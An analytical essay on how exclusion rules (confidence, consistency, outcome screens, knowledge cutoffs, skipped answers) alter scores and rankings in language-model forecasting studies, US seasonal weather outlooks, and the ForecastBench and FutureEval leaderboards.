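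A contradiction between a model's forecasts is hard to use because it doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, because every win by at least 5 points is also a win by at least 1. The smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the adjustment makes it wrong. In that case, a filter that dropped both forecasts would also discard the correct one.

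Their results for different kinds of questions also leave open whether less consistent forecasts are less accurate. GPT-5.1 was much less consistent between an event and its negation on market questions than on dataset questions (a mean squared violation of 0.077 compared with 0.016), but its Brier score was better on market questions (0.145 compared with 0.158). In larger partitions, violations were smaller on market questions (0.120) than on dataset questions (0.328). The two groups of questions also differ in subject and difficulty. A proper test would compare the Brier scores of forecasts that pass a consistency check with those that fail, using one forecaster and one kind of question.

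Even if such a test gave favorable results, a consistency filter could exclude many questions. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the platform questions that Paleka and colleagues used, so a filter at their threshold would have kept only 42% of them. Averaging each forecast with the probability implied by its negation would have kept them all. Consistency can also be reported as a separate score, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does alongside the Brier score.

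### New questions and unequal groups

A confidence filter that works on one set of questions can fail on another. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions under a scoring rule with a threshold τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ. A system that answers only in those cases has an error rate of at most 35% on the questions it answers when τ is 0.65, and at most 15% when τ is 0.85.

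One experiment compared two filters, both calibrated on TriviaQA. The first uses the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true, and the second is a selector trained on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers. The experiment then applied both filters without adjustment to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

| Filter and threshold | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open error rate |
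|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 63.2% |
| Trained selector, 0.65 | 41% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| Model's own judgement, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Trained selector, 0.85 | 20.9% | 11.3% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

Every error rate was within its limit on TriviaQA, but none was on NQ-Open, where both filters scored worse than a system that never answers. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the grading software rejected because of unexpected wording. Correcting the cases that a person had reviewed brought the selector's average score on NQ-Open close to zero but not clearly above it. The TriviaQA row with a 0% error rate is an extreme example of why coverage matters, because the filter let through only 2 of 2,000 answers.

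The same failure can happen within a single test if a model's confidence is less reliable for some groups of cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each of two regions and gets 90 right for region A and 60 right for region B, for an overall accuracy of 75%. A filter keeps 80 right and 2 wrong answers for A, but 25 right and 20 wrong answers for B. Overall accuracy rises to 83% and accuracy for A rises to 98%, but accuracy for B falls to 56%, and people who rely on forecasts for B get only 45 answers instead of 100.

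Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Across five datasets of images and text, abstaining on low-confidence cases could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and it lowered accuracy for some. The problem was worst when a model relied on a misleading cue, such as a photograph's background, that made it confidently wrong about one group. When they trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, abstaining helped every group. In a reply the same year, *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Lee and colleagues proved that abstention improves accuracy for all groups if a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in each, and proposed a training method based on that condition.

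## Forecasting studies that report results with and without exclusions

Four forecasting studies from 2024 to 2026 publish scores with and without an exclusion, and in all four the exclusion changed the ranking of forecasters. The rules variously depend on the crowd's forecast, the outcome, whether the model's answer was usable, and the dates of the question and the model. None filters on option mass, confidence or consistency, so the studies show how exclusions can change a published comparison but don't measure the effect of those filters.

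### Forecasting only when the crowd is unsure

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searches for news, collects six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4 and combines them. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, on up to five dates per question, and compared its forecasts with the crowd forecast each platform showed on the same date. The models are long outdated, but the study is still a clear example of how filtering the cases can reverse the result of a comparison.

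| Forecasts scored | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Share of forecasts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% | 56% |
| At least five relevant articles found | 0.175 | 0.142 | 84% | 94% |
| Both of these, and one of the first three dates | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% | 43% |

Under the joint rule, the system's score became much worse, but the crowd's worsened more, so the system went from 0.030 behind the crowd to 0.007 ahead. Most of the change came from the criterion on the crowd's forecast. The crowd still led by 0.033 with only the article criterion and by 0.024 with only the date criterion.

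Keeping only the questions where the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7 limits how well the crowd can be expected to score, because a calibrated forecast in that range has an expected Brier score between 0.21 and 0.25. The rule removes the forecasts where the crowd was confident and usually right. It doesn't limit the system in the same way, because the system's forecasts on the remaining questions can still be close to 0 or 1. The system beat the crowd on those questions, but neither did much better than a constant forecast of 0.5. Measured against that baseline, the system's skill was 4% and the crowd's was 1%, compared with 28% and 40% on the full set.

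Halawi and colleagues defend the selective setting by pointing out that people in forecasting competitions also choose which questions to answer, and when. All three criteria are known before the outcome, so someone could use the system this way. But using the system's forecasts on the 22% and the crowd's on the rest would improve the crowd's overall score only slightly, from 0.149 to about 0.147. A weighted average of the two on every forecast, with four times as much weight on the crowd, scored 0.146.

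They chose the criteria on a separate validation set of 840 questions, all of which had resolved before the test questions opened. This kept criteria that had worked only by luck from inflating the test results, and the system's advantage did shrink or disappear on the test set. When the crowd was unsure, the system led by 0.047 on the validation set (0.199 against 0.246) but by only 0.002 on the test set. It also beat the crowd on the validation set at early dates and when it found enough articles, but on the test set it did worse than the crowd in both cases. Luck may not explain the whole decline, since they had also tuned the rest of the system on the validation questions, and the test questions may have differed from them.

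The reversal is uncertain. Under the joint rule, the standard errors were 0.005 for the system and 0.004 for the crowd. Halawi and colleagues describe the system's lead of 0.007 as more than 1.5 standard errors. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.0064, and the lead would be about 1.1 standard errors. The true ratio may be higher, because both forecasters answered the same questions and their errors are probably positively correlated, but Halawi and colleagues give no standard error for the difference. They also treat repeated forecasts on one question as independent, which they acknowledge probably understates the standard errors. By the same calculation, the system's deficit of 0.030 on the full set is about seven standard errors.

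Another exclusion affects every row of the table, so comparing the filtered and unfiltered rows can't reveal it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the test set contains only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve that early only if the answer is yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset resolved early in this way. Similar questions where nothing had happened yet were still open, so they never entered the data.

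### Keeping the stocks that moved as the evidence suggested

An exclusion that depends on outcomes changed the ranking in a study of share prices. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained two open models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to look up prices and news for companies in the S&P 500 index and forecast their returns. If p is the forecast return and y the actual one, a forecast in the wrong direction scores zero and a forecast in the right direction scores

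$$100 \times \frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}$$

so higher is better. A forecast of +3% when the price rises 5% scores 75.

The main results cover 396 tasks that passed a "predictability" screen. A task passed if the evidence available on the decision date supported the price move that followed. Nobody could apply this screen when making a forecast, because it requires knowing the return being forecast. Unlike a filter on a model's own probabilities, it keeps the same tasks for every forecaster. The simulations of the forecaster's dilemma showed that selecting cases by their outcomes can favour a worse forecaster.

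For the last test period, March to June 2026, Guo and colleagues also scored all 412 candidate tasks, of which 130 had passed the screen. Each model's score on all 412 is the weighted average of its scores on the 130 and the other 282, so its score on the 282 can be calculated. For the 8B model, it is (412 × 25.91 − 130 × 46.52) / 282 = 16.4. The momentum forecast in the table is a simple baseline that extends recent price trends.

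| Forecaster | Selected tasks (130) | Excluded tasks (282, derived) | All tasks (412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 54.23 | 26.4 | 35.17 |
| Trained 8B model | 46.52 | 16.4 | 25.91 |
| Momentum | 42.48 | 21.8 | 28.33 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.61 | 21.0 | 26.55 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 36.17 | 20.2 | 25.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.09 | 15.2 | 19.27 |

The 30B model ranked first on the selected tasks, the excluded tasks and the full set, so the results still support the claim that training helped it. The 8B model ranked second on the selected tasks, fourth on the full set and fifth on the excluded tasks. Both trained models lost more points between the selected and the excluded tasks than any other forecaster, possibly because they had also trained on tasks that passed the same kind of screen. They learned from cases where the evidence favored the correct outcome, and the main test contained only such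 cases.

The study gives no standard errors for these scores. Scores between 0 and 100 with a mean near 26 can't have a standard deviation above about 44, so the standard error over 412 tasks is at most about 2.2. The 8B model's deficit of 2.4 points against momentum could therefore be due to chance, as could its lead of 4 points on the selected tasks, where the standard error could be as high as 4.4.

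The unscreened results cover only the last of three test periods, so readers cannot check the headline comparison in the same way. In that comparison, the 30B model scored 54.7 on all 396 selected tasks and GLM-5.3 scored 52.4. Removing the last period's 130 tasks from the published figures leaves averages of 54.9 for the 30B model and 64.3 for GLM-5.3 on the other 266, so GLM-5.3 was well ahead in the first two periods and far behind in the third. Guo and colleagues treat the general-purpose models' decline over time as a weakness in forecasting. Leakage is another possible explanation, since GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026 and may have learned in training how prices moved in the earlier periods.

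The disclosure in this study is unusually prominent. The abstract states that the main scores cover only selected tasks and reports that the 8B model did worse than momentum on the full set. The main results table, however, has no information about the 282 tasks.

### Answers that cannot be scored

Sometimes an evaluator has to exclude an answer because there is nothing to score. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast other models' training runs. The forecaster sees the first fifth of a run, such as a curve of falling error, and predicts the rest. Zhao and colleagues divide its mean absolute error on each run by the error of a forecast that repeats the last observed value. The skill score S is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios, so repeating the last value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

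Zhao and colleagues leave two kinds of answer out of their main results, those whose numbers the software can't read and those that are absurd. They define an absurd answer using the range of the observed values. If those values lie between 3 and 4, for example, they discard any answer whose central forecast goes below −2 or above 9 at any point. This rule uses only the forecast and the observed part of the run, so it can't remove a forecast for having turned out wrong. It removed only 40 of 14,278 readable forecasts.

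Some models gave unreadable answers far more often than others. Three small Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, gave no readable forecast on 49%, 52% and 80% of requests, respectively. The rate also depends on how strictly the software checks the format. A check that required the exact output format would have accepted 822 of Claude Opus 5's 1,200 forecasts, while a lenient one accepted 1,181. Nearly all of the answers that only the lenient check accepted had usable numbers but a missing or badly formatted explanation.

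To test whether the missing answers mattered, Zhao and colleagues scored each one as if the model had repeated the last value. That fallback has an error ratio of exactly 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the new skill depends only on the old skill and the coverage c:

$$1 - S_{\text{with fallback}} = (1 - S)^{c}$$

The formula is approximate here because the study weights five groups of runs equally, though the groups differ in size. But it reproduces the published result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fall from 0.60 to 0.48 when the models saw only the curve. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for several models in that condition.

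| Model | Forecasts scored, of 300 | Skill on its own scored forecasts | Skill with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 293 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 217 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 298 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 300 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Without the fallback, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks ahead of the three models listed below it, but with the fallback it ranks behind all three. As with any failed readout, the better ranking depends on what the score is meant to measure.

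Another model's scores on the missing cases can show whether they were harder than the rest. Zhao and colleagues also report the difference between each model and LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program that answered every run, on the runs that the model answered. LC-PFN's skill was 0.62 on all 300 runs and 0.64 on the 217 that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered. This implies a skill of roughly 0.56 on the 83 runs that Gemini did not answer, so those were somewhat harder, at least for LC-PFN. The Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern. Given extra information about each run, it produced only 59 usable forecasts, and LC-PFN's skill on those runs was only about 0.51. An evaluator therefore can't assume that unreadable answers fall on either hard or easy cases.

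Scoring every model on the same runs would avoid the problem, but the shared set shrinks as more models are added. Zhao and colleagues found 282 runs that a core group of strong forecasters had all answered, and the ranking of those forecasters was unchanged on these runs. No run had a valid answer from every model. With the strict format check, one group of 25 runs would have had only 2 that every model answered.

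The study also excludes some runs because of their outcomes. In 17 of its 150 reinforcement-learning runs, where a model learns by trial and reward, the measured value never changed after the observed part. Repeating the last value is then a perfect forecast, so computing the error ratio would require dividing by zero. The scores therefore cover the other 133 runs. Excluding the 17 is hard to avoid with this score, but it doesn't affect all models equally. With full information, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a constant value exactly on 16 of the 17 and Claude Opus 5 on 10. Claude Opus 5 leads on the scored runs, 0.43 to 0.35, and its errors on the excluded runs don't count. The study publishes a separate table for the 17 runs, so readers can take this into account.

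### Removing questions a model may have seen

Exclusions can also make a model look worse. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested language models on past events and limited their searches to articles from before a simulated forecast date. Because a model might still know about an event from its training, they removed a question from a model's score if the question had opened before the model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer says the model has little or no information. The filter is based only on these two dates, not on the forecast or the outcome.

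The effect is clearest in the test without search tools. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so the published percentages are enough to calculate exactly how many of the removed questions a model got right. For example, GPT-5.4 answered 83 of all 120 questions correctly and 29 of the 55 that the filter kept, so it answered 54 of the 65 removed questions correctly.

| Model | Stated cutoff | All 120 questions | Kept questions | Removed questions (derived) |
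|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2% | 52.7% of 55 | 83.1% of 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5% | 66.7% of 108 | 75.0% of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 67.5% | 65.7% of 108 | 83.3% of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% | 54.4% of 68 | 78.8% of 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 60.0% | 52.9% of 68 | 69.2% of 52 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.3% | 53.4% of 118 | 50.0% of 2 |

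The filter removed 54% of GPT-5.4's questions, lowered its accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and moved it from first place to last. Its accuracy was 83.1% on the removed questions and 52.7% on the rest, a difference of almost four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chi and colleagues conclude that the model's unfiltered accuracy partly reflects memorised facts.

Something other than memory could also explain why GPT-5.4 was much more accurate on the 65 removed questions. Most questions in the full benchmark resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, several months after the model's stated cutoff, so many of the removed questions were probably still open at the cutoff. The model could have known how events were developing, but not the answer. Questions that opened that early also tend to run longer, and long-running questions may be easier for other reasons, for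 example if most of them ask about dramatic events that rarely happen. GPT-4o could serve as a control, because its training ended before nearly all of the questions opened. If it was also much more accurate on the 65 older questions than on the 55 newer ones, the older questions were simply easier.

GPT-5.4's last place is also less meaningful than it looks. The filter keeps only questions that opened after a model's cutoff, so each model is scored on a different set, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on its 55 questions has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Those 55 questions also opened after every other model's cutoff. Scoring all six models on them would separate the effect of the filter from the difficulty of the questions.

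Filtering questions by a model's stated cutoff is also imprecise. Paleka and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's information may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. When they told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated one, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They couldn't confirm that the model had information from after its stated cutoff, because news reports in October had already discussed a visit. They suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Either change could remove more of GPT-5.4's 55 questions.

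### Recovering the score of the excluded cases

A filter's effect on a model's own score doesn't show whether the filter helped the model in a comparison. The joint rule made the 2024 system's Brier score much worse but put the system ahead of the crowd. When every forecaster faces the same cases, the lead over a rival on all cases is the weighted average of the leads on the kept and removed cases. In this table, positive numbers favour the first forecaster named.

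| Comparison | Lead on kept cases | Lead on removed cases (derived) | Lead on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system over the crowd, Brier score | 0.007 | about −0.04 | −0.030 |
| Trained 8B stock model over momentum, points | 4.0 | −5.4 | −2.4 |
| Trained 30B stock model over momentum, points | 11.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro over V4 Flash, percentage points | 1.5 | 9.6 | 5.0 |

The DeepSeek models can be compared fairly because they share a cutoff and so were scored on the same questions. Most of V4 Pro's lead came from questions that opened before the cutoff. On the rest, it answered one more question correctly than V4 Flash.

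These studies can't show how often exclusions reverse published rankings. They are studies that chose to publish both sets of results, and their exclusions may differ from those in studies that published only one. They do show how much a reader can recover when a table has the right columns. Rearranging the weighted average of kept and removed cases gives the removed-case score R from the unfiltered score U, the filtered score K and the coverage c:

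$$R = \frac{U - cK}{1-c}$$

This works only if c is a share of the same units that the score averages over. In the stock study, each task counts once, so the derived scores are exact apart from rounding. Halawi and colleagues average the forecasts on each question, then average over questions. The joint rule kept 22% of forecasts and 43% of questions, and neither figure is exactly c. Using 22% gives scores on the removed cases of about 0.162 for the system and 0.121 for the crowd. Using 43% gives 0.133 and 0.075. The crowd is clearly ahead either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

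A mistake in the coverage matters just as much. For the rule that kept only the first three dates, the paper's table gives a coverage of 84% of forecasts, but its text gives 66%. The lower figure is more plausible because questions had 4.3 usable dates on average, so the first three could make up at most about 70% of forecasts. The crowd's score on the later dates works out to 0.124 if coverage was 66%, but would be about a third lower, at 0.081, if it was 84%.

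Rounding becomes a problem when a filter removes very few cases. If rounding can change each published score by up to h, the error in R can be as large as

$$\frac{h(1+c)}{1-c}$$

For Brier scores reported to three decimals, h is 0.0005. The recovered score is then accurate to within 0.001 at 22% coverage and 0.006 at 84%, but only to within 0.05 at 98%. An evaluator who drops 2% of cases should therefore publish the score for those cases, because readers can't recover it reliably from the other two scores.

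The four studies differ in what they give readers to work with.

| Study | Coverage | Same cases for every forecaster | Uncertainty | Score on removed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Percentages of forecasts and questions | Yes | Standard error for each forecaster | Approximate |
| Guo and colleagues (stocks) | Exact counts | Yes | None for the two sets | Recoverable |
| Zhao and colleagues | Exact counts for each model | In a separate comparison | Intervals for differences between forecasters | Replaced by a fallback |
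| Chi and colleagues | Exact counts for each model | No | None for the two sets | Recoverable |

The best design would combine the exact counts of the stock study with the paired intervals and fallback check of the training-run study, which would take only a few extra columns in the results table. The table would have a row for each forecaster and columns for the kept cases, the removed cases and all cases, with the number of cases at the top of each column. Every forecaster, including the crowd and any simple baseline, would be scored on the same cases in each column. Where a model gave no usable forecast, the table would give the number of missing answers and the score with a stated fallback. An interval for the difference between the two leading forecasters would help readers judge whether a change in ranking could be due to chance.

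## How weather services and forecasting leaderboards score withheld forecasts

Organisations that score forecasts year after year need a standing rule for missing forecasts. Three of the four programmes discussed here, a US weather service and two leaderboards for AI forecasters, give a missing forecast the score of a reference forecast. The reference may be a random guess, the average competitor or a market price, and the better it is, the more a forecaster can gain by withholding a forecast. The fourth programme, a collection of COVID-19 forecasts, compares models only on the cases they share.

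### Two scores for one seasonal outlook

The US Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service, issues maps of the coming season's temperature and precipitation. It divides past seasons into three equally common classes: below normal, near normal and above normal. For each area, the map shows the class that forecasters consider most likely, or "equal chances" if they see no clear signal.

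The Center grades the maps with the Heidke skill score, which compares the number of correct areas with the number that random guessing would get right. Let T be the number of areas and H the number of hits, meaning areas where the favoured class occurred. With three equal classes, a random guess is right a third of the time, so

$$SS = 100 \times \frac{H - T/3}{T - T/3} = 100 \times \frac{H - T/3}{2T/3}$$

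In the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, a score of 100 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −50 is the worst possible, meaning every area on the map is wrong.

An equal-chances area has no favoured class, so it can't be a hit or a miss. The Center deals with this in two ways. Its first score, SS1, leaves these areas out and uses only the T₁ areas with a favoured class, of which H₁ are hits:

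$$SS_1 = 100 \times \frac{H_1 - T_1/3}{2T_1/3}$$

The second score, SS2, covers every area and counts a third of the equal-chances areas as correct. The number of hits becomes H₁ + (T − T₁)/3. When we subtract the T/3 hits expected by chance, the credit for the equal-chances areas cancels:

$$SS_2 = 100 \times \frac{H_1 + (T-T_1)/3 - T/3}{2T/3} = 100 \times \frac{H_1 - T_1/3}{2T/3} = SS_1 \times \frac{T_1}{T}$$

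T₁/T is the coverage, C, so SS2 = SS1 × C. The Climate Prediction Center gives this result in the notes to a land-surface outlook with 102 areas. If that outlook favoured a class in 60 areas and was right in 30 of them, SS1 would be 25, coverage would be 59% and SS2 would be 14.7.

The table shows both scores for two consecutive winters, one in a good year and one in a bad year. The scores come from *Grading the 2019-2020 Winter Outlook* (Di Liberto, 2020) and *Grading the 2020-2021 Winter Outlook* (Di Liberto, 2021). The coverage in the last column is SS2 divided by SS1.

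| Winter outlook | Favoured areas (SS1) | All areas (SS2) | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 2019–20 | Over 70 | 47 | At most about 67% |
| Precipitation, 2019–20 | 34 | 20 | About 59% |
| Temperature, 2020–21 | −22 | −17 | About 77% |

In the first winter, the temperature outlook was right in more than 80% of the areas where it favoured a class. In the second, it was right in about 19%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Leaving out the equal-chances areas raised the first winter's score and lowered the second's.

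Dividing by the coverage can enlarge a score but can't change its sign, so an outlook with no skill over the whole map has none on the favoured areas either. A reader can also calculate any one of the three numbers (the two scores and the coverage) from the other two. *Seasonal Verification Part 2*, an article from the US government's climate website, charts outlooks since 1995 and puts the long-run average scores for temperature at about 12 for all areas and 22 for favoured areas. Forecasters therefore favoured a class in roughly 55% of areas.

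Di Liberto gives average winter precipitation scores of 18 for all areas (SS2) and 8 for favoured areas (SS1), but the two figures were probably swapped by mistake. The identity implies that SS2 can't be higher than SS1 for a single outlook with positive skill. The average SS2 over many winters could be higher, but only if the outlooks with high coverage were much better than those with low coverage.

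### When the identity fails

SS2 scores the published map as if the equal-chances areas were filled with guesses, so it can differ from what the forecasters would have scored if they had been forced to favour a class everywhere. Suppose they privately leaned towards "above normal" in the 42 equal-chances areas of the example. If that was right in 20 of them, their score over all 102 areas would have been 23.5 rather than 14.7, and if it was right in only 8, the score would have been 5.9. Nobody can calculate these scores from SS1 and the coverage.

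The identity also fails for averages. If one season has an SS1 of 40 with 80% coverage and the next has an SS1 of 0 with 20% coverage, the average SS1 is 20 and the average coverage is 50%. Their product is 10, but the average SS2 is 16. The 55% above is therefore an approximation.

For Brier scores, the identity needs an extra condition. If the reference forecast replaces every withheld forecast, then

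$$\text{Skill}_{\text{all}} = C \times \frac{BS_{\text{reference, kept}}}{BS_{\text{reference, all}}} \times \text{Skill}_{\text{kept}}$$

The fraction in the middle is 1 if the reference is a constant 0.5, because that forecast scores 0.25 on every question. In the earlier example, where the model kept 70 of 100 questions and scored 0.14 on them, its skill is 0.44 on the kept questions and 0.7 × 0.44, or 0.31, overall. If the reference is instead a constant forecast at the base rate of 29%, the skill is 0.17 on the kept questions and 0.10 overall, rather than 0.7 × 0.17, or 0.12, because the base-rate forecast does better on the kept questions than on the rest. The Heidke score avoids this problem because a random guess has the same expected score in every area.

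The drawback of that simplicity is that a random guess is easy to beat in a warming climate. Most of the contiguous United States was warmer than average in the winter of 2019–20, so a map that favoured "above normal" everywhere would have earned a high score without using any information about that particular winter. Di Liberto names the two largest sources of skill in these outlooks as the long-term trend and ENSO, the cycle of warming and cooling in the tropical Pacific that includes El Niño and La Niña.

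*Seasonal Verification Part 2* notes that the score for favoured areas (SS1) encourages caution, while the score for all areas (SS2) encourages risk. In the example with 30 hits in 60 areas, suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of "above normal" in one more area. Favouring that class raises the expected SS2 slightly, from 14.7 to 14.8, because 40% is more than a third. It lowers the expected SS1 from 25 to about 24.8, because 40% is below the 50% hit rate so far. A forecaster who cared only about SS1 could favour a class in only the safest area. If that forecast were right, SS1 would be 100 and SS2 would be 1.

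Publishing both scores removes most of the benefit of either strategy. The Climate Prediction Center also helps by announcing its equal-chances areas before the season begins, unlike researchers who rank a weather network's predictions by confidence and score only the top tenth. The Center warns that it is dangerous to point to cases where a method was right, particularly after the fact and when the method's overall skill is zero or worse.

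### ForecastBench's minimum coverage and fallback values

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions and half are dataset questions, such as whether a share price will rise. Every model must answer all of them, and a missing forecast counts as a model error (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025).

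The benchmark replaces each missing forecast with a fallback. On dataset questions the fallback is 0.5. On market questions it is the crowd's forecast, or market price, on the day the forecasts were due. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some may find this too generous, but they chose it because a model could otherwise gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites. They report that the top models answered every question, so the fallback didn't affect them.

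Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, adds that a model needs 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard. The official entry guide, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), mentions a 50-day wait before a model is listed but no coverage threshold, so the 95% figure comes from Dominus alone. Dominus also writes that missing forecasts are filled at 0.5. That agrees with the paper only for dataset questions, and when Dominus checked the scoring data, the fallback on market questions was always the price on the due date.

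The value of a missing market forecast depends on how ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. Raw Brier scores are a poor basis for ranking forecasters who answered different questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain. On the main leaderboard, which allows any tools, the benchmark therefore subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. If p is the forecast, m the price on the due date and o the outcome, the adjusted score is

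$$(p - o)^2 - (m - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. For a missing forecast, p equals m, so the score is zero.

Zero is a good score on this scale. Dominus tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, and 442 of them did significantly worse than the price on the due date. A model that copies the price in its prompt also does worse than one that gives no answer, because the prompt price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, while a missing answer is filled in with the due-date price. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had 0.0767.

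The minimum coverage is therefore essential, because without it a model could skip every market question and receive the market's own score. ForecastBench publishes scores on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. In August 2026, matching the due-date price scored 72.26, and by Dominus's count, 239 of the 273 listed entries scored no higher on market questions.

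With 95% coverage, the gain from skipping is small. A model that is on average 0.05 worse than the market would improve its adjusted score by 0.0025 if it skipped a random 5% of market questions. It could gain more by skipping those where its forecast is furthest from the market price. A calibrated forecaster can't expect to gain by skipping dataset questions, because its expected Brier score is never worse than the fallback's 0.25. An overconfident model could still gain by skipping the questions that are hardest for it.

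### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Dataset questions have no market price to subtract, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each Brier score as the sum of a term for the forecaster, a term for the question and random error. If two forecasters answered the same questions and one scored 0.02 better, the model estimates their difference as 0.02. If they share no questions, it compares them through other forecasters that share questions with both.

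The comparison with human experts depends heavily on this method. ForecastBench's human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, and Bastani and colleagues describe that comparison as fully extrapolated through intermediate models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism of the leaderboard in general. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the benchmark's own team agrees on the facts.

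Dominus found that a forecaster's lead over the market depends on how hard the question is, which makes subtracting the market's score an unfair adjustment. In 423,396 resolved forecasts, forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 0.5 and worst when it was near 0 or 1, with a difference of 0.035 between the extremes. A model that answered only when the price was near 0.5 would therefore look better even after the adjustment. Halawi and colleagues' rule selects these cases by keeping questions with a crowd forecast between 0.3 and 0.7.

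Scores at the top of the leaderboard are close enough for withheld forecasts to matter. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. By August, according to Dominus, an AI system called Cassi had a Brier Index of 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016), so the intervals mostly overlap. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference between easy and hard questions was 0.013, nearly three times the gap between those two adjusted scores.

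The superforecasters' mix of questions doesn't seem to have helped them. When Dominus reweighted it to match the full pool, their adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Their published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted score before converting it to the index, and that average had risen by 37% as more questions resolved, so the April and August indexes can't be compared.

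### FutureEval's zero for a skipped question

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters (bots) under the name FutureEval. It gives each forecast a peer score, which compares it with the other bots' forecasts on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A positive peer score is better than average, and the peer scores on each question sum to zero.

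Metaculus gives a bot zero for a question it skips, and the bot's rank depends on the sum of its scores. Dividing that sum by the total number of questions gives the bot's average score on the questions it answered multiplied by its coverage, the share of questions it answered. The same relationship holds for the Climate Prediction Center's scores, but there a zero represents a random guess, while on Metaculus it represents the average competitor.

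This rule encourages a good bot to answer every question, since each one with a positive expected score adds to its total. The prize money strengthens the incentive because each bot's share is proportional to the square of its total, so a bot with twice another's total earns four times as much. A bot whose expected score on a question is below average does better by skipping it, and a bot that is worse than average on every question would rank higher if it answered none.

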